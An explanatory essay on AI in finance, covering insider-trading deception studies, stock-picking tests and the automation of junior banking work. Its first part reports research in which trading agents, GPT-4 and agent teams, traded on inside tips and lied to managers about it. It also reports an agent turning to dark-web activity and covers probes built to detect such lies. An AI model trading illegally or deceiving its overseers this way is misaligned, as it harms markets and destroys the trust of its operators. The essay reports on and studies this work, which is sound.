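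*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) makes a version of this argument about research on AI deception in general, and cites the insider trading study as an example. It compares the field to attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes sign language. One chimp, Nim, seemed to be learning well until his own researcher studied the videos and found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting the right signs. A model in an elaborate fictional scenario may likewise be doing what the scenario prompts it to do, which reveals very little about how it behaves elsewhere. Summerfield and colleagues don't dismiss the danger, and they work at the UK AI Security Institute, which grew out of the government taskforce that presented Apollo's demonstration at the 2023 summit.

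Apollo had already conceded much of this. The paper covered a single example, and Apollo wrote that it would not estimate how likely the behavior was in practice but would "treat this as an existence proof." Hobbhahn told the BBC that Apollo had had to look for such a scenario, which he found "a little bit soothing." He also said that GPT-4 wasn't plotting and that the deception was "more of an accident." But he thought the existence of the deception showed how hard it is to train a model properly, and that honesty is harder to train than helpfulness.

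That seems a fair defense of a modest claim. OpenAI had trained GPT-4 to be harmless and honest, and it lied without being told to. The versions of the prompt without pressure also help, because they show what triggered the behavior. They don't fully answer the objection, since taking the crisis out of the story also removes the need for a crime. The 75% is therefore a much better measure of how GPT-4 behaves in this script than of how it behaves in general.

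The objection is less comforting to anyone who plans to use such a system. Real firms do tell their traders that the last quarter was terrible and that everyone is counting on them. A bank that installs a trading agent will give it a role, a profit goal and an inbox, and some of the messages will contain inside information. If the agent illegally trades on it, it won't help the bank much that the agent was only playing a part.

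*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) tried to find out what causes the lie by rerunning parts of the scenario on two newer models, Google's Gemma 4 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.6. The experiments measured how strongly each model favored a false answer before it answered. In some versions, Amy already knew about Sally's tip, so a lie could not fool her. When Amy did not know about the tip, the preference for concealment was 33 percentage points higher in Gemma and 13 points higher in Qwen.

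This is decent evidence that the models were responding to whether the lie could work. But the effect depended heavily on how the question was worded, and for Qwen it ranged from 25 points down to 1. Shkolnikov also compared a prompt that gave the model a reason to conceal the tip with one that spelled out the tactic of crediting public analysis. Spelling out the tactic raised the preference for concealment by another 48 points in Gemma and 24 in Qwen. Shkolnikov concludes that nobody has yet shown that the goal of deceiving is the model's own.

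### Alpha's successors

OpenAI has replaced GPT-4 several times, so its rates are those of an older model. In 2025, DeLeeuw and colleagues wrote 149 versions of the insider trading prompt and gave them to one of Meta's Llama models, which refused most of them. That fits Hobbhahn's remark that the behavior was fairly hard to find.

The misconduct was easier to find when several AI agents worked together. In *When Agents Collude*, Onyame, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran the scenario on seven models that anyone can download and run, mostly from 2024 and early 2025. In some runs a single agent did everything, and in others three agents split the work. Maya gathered information, Noah recommended a strategy, and Elena made the trade and reported to management. The researchers ran each combination of model, instructions and pressure 100 times.

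Single agents made the illegal trade in 35.4% of runs and teams in 68.2%. Both hid the reason in about 91% of the runs in which they traded, so the main difference was how often they traded. Teams may have traded more often because the tip reaches Elena as a colleague's recommendation, after two others have treated it as normal business.

Onyame and colleagues also varied what the prompt said about the risk of getting caught. Whether that risk was high or low, teams kept up the lie under questioning more often than single agents. The gap was widest when the firm's survival was at stake, with teams keeping up the lie in 87% of runs and single agents in 36%. Under the same threat, teams told to behave ethically still kept up the lie in 80% of runs.

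Training worked much better. The researchers first trained the models on general examples of honesty, none of them about trading. In the second stage, each model wrote its own answers and was trained to choose each next word more like a small model that had already had honesty training. Across all conditions, sustained lying by teams fell from 62% of runs to 30% after the first stage and 15% after the second. For single agents, it fell from 31% to 16% and then 6%. The models lost little ability, at most about three points on a test of school mathematics. These results are encouraging, though 15% would still be a high rate of sustained lying for a trading desk.

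Apollo has worked instead on detecting the lie with probes, which are simple classifiers applied to the long lists of numbers a language model computes as it processes text. Researchers train a probe by comparing the numbers when a model is honest with the numbers when it is deceptive. According to Bajwa and Poesio's *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026), Apollo's Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained several kinds of probe on a Llama model in 2025 and tested them on its attempts to conceal insider trading. The most successful kind used logistic regression, a standard statistical method for separating two groups.

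A probe that works on one kind of lie may miss another. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) trained probes on a smaller Llama model's lies in role-playing games and tested them on Apollo's trading data. They scored each probe by how often it ranked a random deceptive response above a random honest one, so guessing would score 0.5. The probe scored 0.874 on answers to the follow-up question but only 0.706 on the original reports to the manager. Restricting it to patterns that another AI model judged likely to apply elsewhere raised its score on the reports to 0.881.

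Zhang and colleagues built a probe for false claims that scored 0.979 on the same kind of measure. But when they set it to raise false alarms on only 1% of ordinary turns, it caught 19% of the runs with false claims. A compliance department watching thousands of agents would need a false alarm rate that low, so it would miss most of the false claims.

That study mainly tested how often newer models deceive their users on errands such as shopping returns and splitting bills, rather than on trading. Each task included some pressure, such as an order from someone in authority or a broken file. An AI judge found deception in about 25% of the runs it could judge for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 15% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 13% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. It found deception in under 2% for GPT-6 Astra and none for Claude Opus 5. These figures can't be compared with GPT-4's because the tasks are so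 different, but they show that current models vary widely under pressure and that some nearly always tell the truth about what they did.

In *Claude Coke*, Hollbeck, Peters and colleagues (2026) returned to financial pressure, but let it build up without emailing the agents about a bad quarter. They put AI agents in charge of small simulated businesses and told them to make a profit. Many of the businesses went bankrupt, partly because the agents coordinated badly with each other. Losing money changed which tools the agents used to recover it, and their choices were often harmful, including activity on the dark web.

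## AI stock pickers and AI junior bankers

Insider trading makes money because the trader knows something the market doesn't. Without a tip like Sally's, an AI has to make money from information that everyone can see. In his May 6 column, *ChatGPT Can’t Pick the Stocks*, Levine (2026) described two ways to try. The first is to train a machine learning model on historical stock prices and buy whatever it predicts will rise, which is roughly what a quantitative hedge fund does. The second is to subscribe to ChatGPT, tell it that it is a brilliant portfolio manager and ask it which stocks will go up.

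### Robot Warren Buffett

Levine had told a longer version in a March 2025 column, which the blog post *A Blacker Black Box* (2025) quotes at length. In that version, you ask a large language model for a report on Nvidia in the style of Warren Buffett, and you buy the stock if robot Buffett says to. Levine called this "sort of insane and wasteful and indirect," since somebody has to build a machine that convincingly mimics human thought before you can ask it about one stock. He thought firms such as Renaissance Technologies had done very well with the first way, and he described the second, asking robot Buffett, as "mostly me making a joke."

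Levine did see some advantages in Robot Buffett. Somebody else has already paid for the language model, and you can rent it for $20 a month, while Renaissance doesn't rent out its stock model to anyone. Robot Buffett also writes a memo with its reasons, which you can check, while a price model might combine 37,314 sets of data into one signal and offer no explanation beyond the data.

The blogger replied that the memo makes things worse. Nobody knows everything in a language model's training text, so a memo that sounds like Buffett may be based on an idea from a day trader or a horoscope.

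*From Knowing to Doing* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives the blogger some support. The researchers gave a model numbers based on the prices and trading volumes of Chinese stocks. When the ticker symbols were the only other information, it recommended one stock as a "defensive blue-chip." When the researchers hid the tickers but kept the numbers, it declined to trade in all 25 trials. The reasons in the memo recommending the stock came from what the model remembered about a famous company, although a reader would have assumed it had analyzed the numbers.

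### Old news and other customers

Even a very clever chatbot has trouble profiting from public information, because other traders have usually acted on it already. Suppose a company's shares trade at $100 and it announces earnings that make them worth $110. Traders buy until the price is close to $110. An AI that reads the announcement that evening and correctly concludes that it is excellent news has to pay about $110 a share, so it gains little from being right.

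*LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (Wang, 2026) shows how easily a test can miss this. A simple rule bought stocks after good earnings headlines and bet against them after bad ones. When the test matched headlines to prices by date, the rule made 0.32% per trade. But 178 of the headlines had come out after the market closed, so the test let the rule trade at prices from before the news. When the rule had to wait for the next morning's opening price, it lost about 0.07% per trade.

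If a million people ask the same $20 portfolio manager for a stock and get the same answer, the first buyers push up the price and the rest overpay. Switching to another company's chatbot may not help much. In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) had seven models trade in 64 invented market situations. After setting aside the part of each trade that responded to a gap between a stock's price and its value, they found that the more capable two models were, the more alike they traded. Having the same maker had no significant effect.

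In a simulated market, AI traders with good information moved prices closer to true values, which helps the market but leaves less profit for each trader. When all of them received the same misleading commentary, pricing errors rose to between five and seven times the baseline.

People who like AI have had these doubts for a while. Greg Jensen, co-chief investment officer of the hedge fund Bridgewater, invested early in OpenAI but called picking stocks with language models "a hopeless path" (Fortune, 2023).

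### Two weeks in the Alpha Arena

Levine's column coincided with a Bloomberg report, republished by ThinkAdvisor, on contests between AI traders. In the best known of them, Alpha Arena, the startup Nof1 gave eight leading models $10,000 each in each of four contests and let them trade US technology stocks for two weeks. Together the models lost about a third of the money, and only six of the 32 results were profitable. Grok 4.20, which made 158 trades, had the best result. Alibaba's Qwen made 1,418 trades under the same instructions.

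新浪网's *把AI大模型放到真实金融交易市场，Alpha Arena的两季实验测试出了什么？* (2026) gives the same count of six and reports that the four contests ran side by side from November 20, 2025, to early December. The results were therefore already five months old when they made news. The models traded tokens that tracked technology shares rather than the shares themselves. One contest was a baseline, one forced the models to cut their losses strictly, one showed them their rivals' standings and one removed the limits on borrowing. Grok made 34.59% in the contest where it could see its rivals' standings, but 12.11% across all four.

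Frequent trading is expensive. If every trade involves half the account and costs 0.05% of the amount traded, 158 trades use up about 4% of the money and 1,418 use up about 30%. A model that trades 1,418 times needs to pick very good trades just to break even.

The contests are much weaker evidence of which model is best. An earlier Alpha Arena season, in cryptocurrency, produced nearly the opposite result. Qwen won with a 22% gain on only 43 trades, while an older version of Grok lost 45%. The 32 results also aren't independent, since the same eight models traded the same few stocks in the same two weeks.

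Wang's numbers give a rough measure of how much of this is luck. Two runs of the same model that differed only in a random setting ended 5.2 percentage points apart on average. Even with about a year of daily returns, the standard error on a model's stock-picking skill was about 7.2 points a year, so a model would have to beat the market by more than 14 points to fairly rule out luck. Two weeks contain about a twenty-fifth as many trading days, which makes the standard error about five times as large, because it shrinks with the square root of the amount of data. To stand out over two weeks, a model would have to beat the market at an annual rate of more than 70 points.

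It is also easy to find a winner if you run enough contests. ThinkAdvisor cites the blog Flat Circle, which tracked 11 contests. Every contest had at least one model that made money, but the median model made money in only two.

### Longer tests and newer models

Newer models have done somewhat better. HKU Business School's *Testing AI in the Real World* reports on ten models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, that traded mainly currencies for six weeks from April 2026. Their returns ranged from a 9.9% gain for Qwen to a 15.1% loss for DeepSeek. In *LiveMACE*, Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2026) gave five models pretend money to trade at live prices for 30 days that spring. GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek each gained nearly 6% in one version of the test, though the rankings kept changing during the month.

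You can make money in stocks without picking any, by owning all of them. Levine (2026), in *AI Can Manage Your Mutual Fund*, recalled how finance academics "spoiled the party" for professional fund managers by pointing this out. An AI stock picker therefore has to beat a fund that just buys the whole market.

Zhu and colleagues tested ten models against that standard on Chinese stocks from January 2024 to April 2026, hiding company names and dates so that the models could not draw on memorized results. Klement (2026) notes in *AI cannot pick stocks* that five of the ten beat the index, and that Qwen 3.6 Plus made 85.3% against the index's 36.9%. The researchers then subtracted what each portfolio had earned from the market as a whole and from its style. A portfolio full of volatile stocks, for instance, will do well when volatile stocks do, even if its owner knows nothing about the companies.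 The remainder, called alpha, reflects skill at choosing stocks. Claude Opus 4.7 had an alpha of 0.2% over the whole period, and the other nine had negative alphas.

Wang ran six models 91 times in three US markets: the crash and recovery of 2020, the long fall of 2022, and the rise of 2026. No run had a statistically significant alpha. The models' trades did about as well as buying or selling a random stock from the same sector. The models favored stocks with good news, but removing the headlines made no measurable difference to their returns. A fund tracking the S&P 500 gained 12.1% in the 2026 period, and no model averaged more than 8.1%.

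The models also sold as the market fell and were slow to buy back. They had 69% of their money in stocks at the market's peak in February 2020, 14% at the bottom in March, and only 42% at the end of June, after most of the recovery. Levine (2026), in *Robot Retail Investors*, starts by describing people who sell a falling stock because they can't bear to lose more, which pushes it down further. It seems that investors can now pay for an AI model that sells in the same way.

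Results from real customers are no better. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (2026) covers two large groups of AI agents, including 3,505 that traded their users' cryptocurrency for 21 days. It finds no sign that either group could predict which way prices would move.

This is fairly strong evidence against the second way as Levine describes it, but Wang tested small and mid-sized models, and the labs' best ones might do better. Anyone who owns an AI that can pick stocks also has a good reason not to enter it in a public contest. Izydorczyk (2026), in *When AI Trading Works, You Won't Hear About It*, calls the public results so far "indistinguishable from random," but expects the first people who succeed to keep it to themselves for a while.

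Language models may be more useful to someone who already has an idea. In *Large Language Models and Stock Investing*, a working paper from Spain's market regulator, Crisóstomo and Mykhalyuk (2026) found that chatbots could beat the market when people guided and supervised them closely. Without supervision, the chatbots gave advice that contained financial misconceptions and outdated or invented facts. Wang found that the models followed rules well. Telling one of OpenAI's models to keep 30% in cash when markets looked uncertain cut its share in stocks by 30 percentage points. In both cases a person supplies the judgment, so the chatbot is an assistant to the brilliant portfolio manager.

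### Traders nobody can check

An AI that really could beat the market would raise a different worry, which Brunnermeier (2026) calls "asymmetric understanding" in *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance*, a paper for the Federal Reserve's Jackson Hole conference in August. Buyers and sellers often know different things. The seller of a used car may know the brakes are bad, for example, but could explain this to the buyer in one sentence. Brunnermeier worries that an AI agent may act on patterns that nobody can translate into human concepts, so even an honest explanation would be useless.

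If people also can't fully describe an AI's goals in their own terms, they can't write complete instructions for it or detect from outside that it is misaligned. Apollo's researchers caught GPT-4 trading on inside information partly because it had written down its reasoning in plain English. Brunnermeier thinks kill switches would be partly an illusion in this scenario, and suggests keeping some markets separate so that people have something to fall back on.

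He presents all this as a speculative bad case, and thinks AI's benefits to finance probably outweigh the risks. He begins his acknowledgments by thanking Claude Fable, an Anthropic model, for its comments.

Today's chatbot traders are not very mysterious, since Wang could predict much of their buying from how positive the recent news about a stock was. The worry applies better to Levine's first way, because Brunnermeier expects misalignment to arise most naturally in systems that learn to maximize an explicit objective, such as trading profit. Those systems also have a record of making money. A hedge fund choosing between a profitable trader it can't understand and a transparent one that loses money will probably choose the profitable one.

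### Detail-oriented

Junior bankers' work is more promising to automate than stock picking, because a competent banker can check a spreadsheet in an afternoon, while it can take years to find out whether someone is good at picking stocks.

In his October 21 column, *OpenAI Is Building a Banker*, Levine (2025) writes that junior bankers start right out of college, prepare materials for client meetings and build financial models in Excel. They are unlikely to have brilliant insights into what a client needs, so they mostly put together what their bosses ask for, using pages from earlier pitches. About the only way to stand out is to avoid embarrassing mistakes, which is why the classic praise for a good analyst is "detail-oriented."

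Small mistakes can also be expensive. A common kind of model values a company by estimating its future cash flows and discounting them, because money later is worth less than money now. Suppose a business will produce $100 million next year, and its cash flows will grow 2% a year forever. At a discount rate of 10%, you divide $100 million by 8%, the difference between the two rates, and get $1.25 billion. If a tired analyst types 3% growth instead of 2%, you divide by 7% and get $1.43 billion, about $180 million more.

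*OpenAI looks to replace the drudgery of junior bankers' workload* (El Chmouri, 2025) reports that analysts typically spend more than 80 hours a week at their desks when a deal is live. They spend much of that time revising slides repeatedly, and the standard request from their bosses is "pls fix."

### Project Mercury

El Chmouri revealed that OpenAI was using more than 100 former investment bankers to help automate this work, in a secretive project called Mercury. They came from firms such as JPMorgan, Morgan Stanley and Goldman Sachs, and earned $150 an hour to write prompts and build financial models of deals such as initial public offerings and restructurings. Applicants had a 20-minute interview with a chatbot, then took a test on financial statements and another on modeling.

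Contractors were paid by the hour, and each was supposed to submit one Excel model a week, with the right margins and the percentages in italics. A reviewer sent back comments, much like the "pls fix" requests that some of the contractors had left banking to get away from. The contractor then fixed the problems before the model went into OpenAI's systems.

Most junior bankers leave after about two years, worn out by the work. In *OpenAI is paying former investment bankers $300,000 a year*, Baab (2025) quotes Levine's line that former junior bankers might be "perfectly happy to train a robot to replace junior bankers." The $300,000 figure assumes full-time hours and is more than most entry-level banking jobs pay.

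Levine is right about the incentives. Former analysts know how to do the job and no longer need it, while many of the people who will want it next are still in college and have no say. The current MBA students at Harvard and MIT who also took part were an exception, since some of them may want to go into banking after they graduate.

Levine's imaginary superintelligence would run every business, and Mercury is a modest start on one of them. It is also a sensible way to train an AI, because a language model can learn what a financial model is from public text, but banks don't publish most of the ones they build, and they don't publish the arguments about margins.

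### Two-thirds fewer analysts

News outlets were already reporting on the threat to junior bankers' jobs before Mercury. Lake (2025), in *Junior analysts, beware*, recounts a 2024 New York Times report that big banks were considering cutting analyst hiring by as much as two-thirds. The figure came from unnamed people and was an option rather than a forecast.

By October 2025 the large banks had made few such cuts. Rob Langrick of the CFA Institute told Baab that there had "not been too many examples" of large firms reducing their graduate intake, and he called the idea that AI will fully replace junior bankers "overstated." The institute sells exams to aspiring investment analysts, so it has some interest in saying this, but cuts of two-thirds at several famous banks would have been hard to miss.

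Langrick also expected banks to use any time they saved to make more pitches, which seems plausible. If AI halves the work in a pitch, a bank can employ half as many analysts or make twice as many pitches. Its competitors have the same software, and a bank that makes fewer pitches may lose business to them. The banks could all end up making twice as many pitches for the same number of deals, while their analysts work as much as before.

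The technology has improved since then. Gabe Stengel, a founder of Rogo, which sells AI to banks, said in a 2026 podcast interview that models could do basically anything a junior banker does, given the right instructions and background. He said this became true around the release of Claude Opus 4.5, at the end of 2025. 华尔街见闻 published the interview in Chinese. If Stengel is right, banks made the hiring decisions Langrick described before they had a real alternative to junior bankers.

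Stengel is selling the alternative, but banks are interested. Citi, Barclays and several other banks have invested in Rogo, and JPMorgan and Bank of America use it. With one Rogo feature, a senior banker can mark up a presentation and email it to the AI, which returns a corrected version in 20 minutes instead of two days. The junior banker on the deal gets a notice and a record of every change, and can step in if something looks wrong.

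So even Rogo, the company with the most to gain from replacing junior bankers, has designed a product that assumes banks still have them. That may be partly because Rogo charges banks for each user and would lose revenue if they cut too many. Stengel would prefer to charge for finished work, such as a complete document for selling a company. Rogo would then lose no revenue if a bank let its junior bankers go.

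### Learning by checking

Junior bankers have mixed feelings about losing grunt work to AI. Bloomberg's *Junior Bankers Say Grunt Work Matters as AI Takes On Hated Tasks* (2025) found them anxious about their jobs and about what they might miss by skipping that work. Baab says they could miss out on a feel for the numbers, which people get by building models themselves and seeing how changing an input affects the output.

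The usual reply is that junior bankers will shift to checking the AI's work. Michael Ashley Schulman, an investment officer, told Lake that entry-level bankers may go from gathering data to making sure the AI got it right, though he also expected banks to need fewer of them. Langrick thinks junior bankers will sign off on the AI's work and see real decisions earlier in their careers.

That would be a better job in some ways, but checking is hard for someone who has never done the work. The analyst who typed 3% instead of 2% has built the model and knows where the growth rate goes. A new analyst looking at a finished valuation of $1.43 billion, with perfect margins and italic percentages, has little reason to suspect an error. One former analyst told Baab that checking an AI's output also seems like "low-status work," which won't help attract careful people.

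Banks could deal with this by making new analysts build some models by hand as training, even when the software is faster. But most of those analysts leave after two years, so the bank would be paying to develop judgment that they will soon use elsewhere. Each bank would rather hire experienced bankers that another bank has trained. Langrick said some professionals were already worried that without a generation of junior bankers, firms would have no one to succeed their senior ones.
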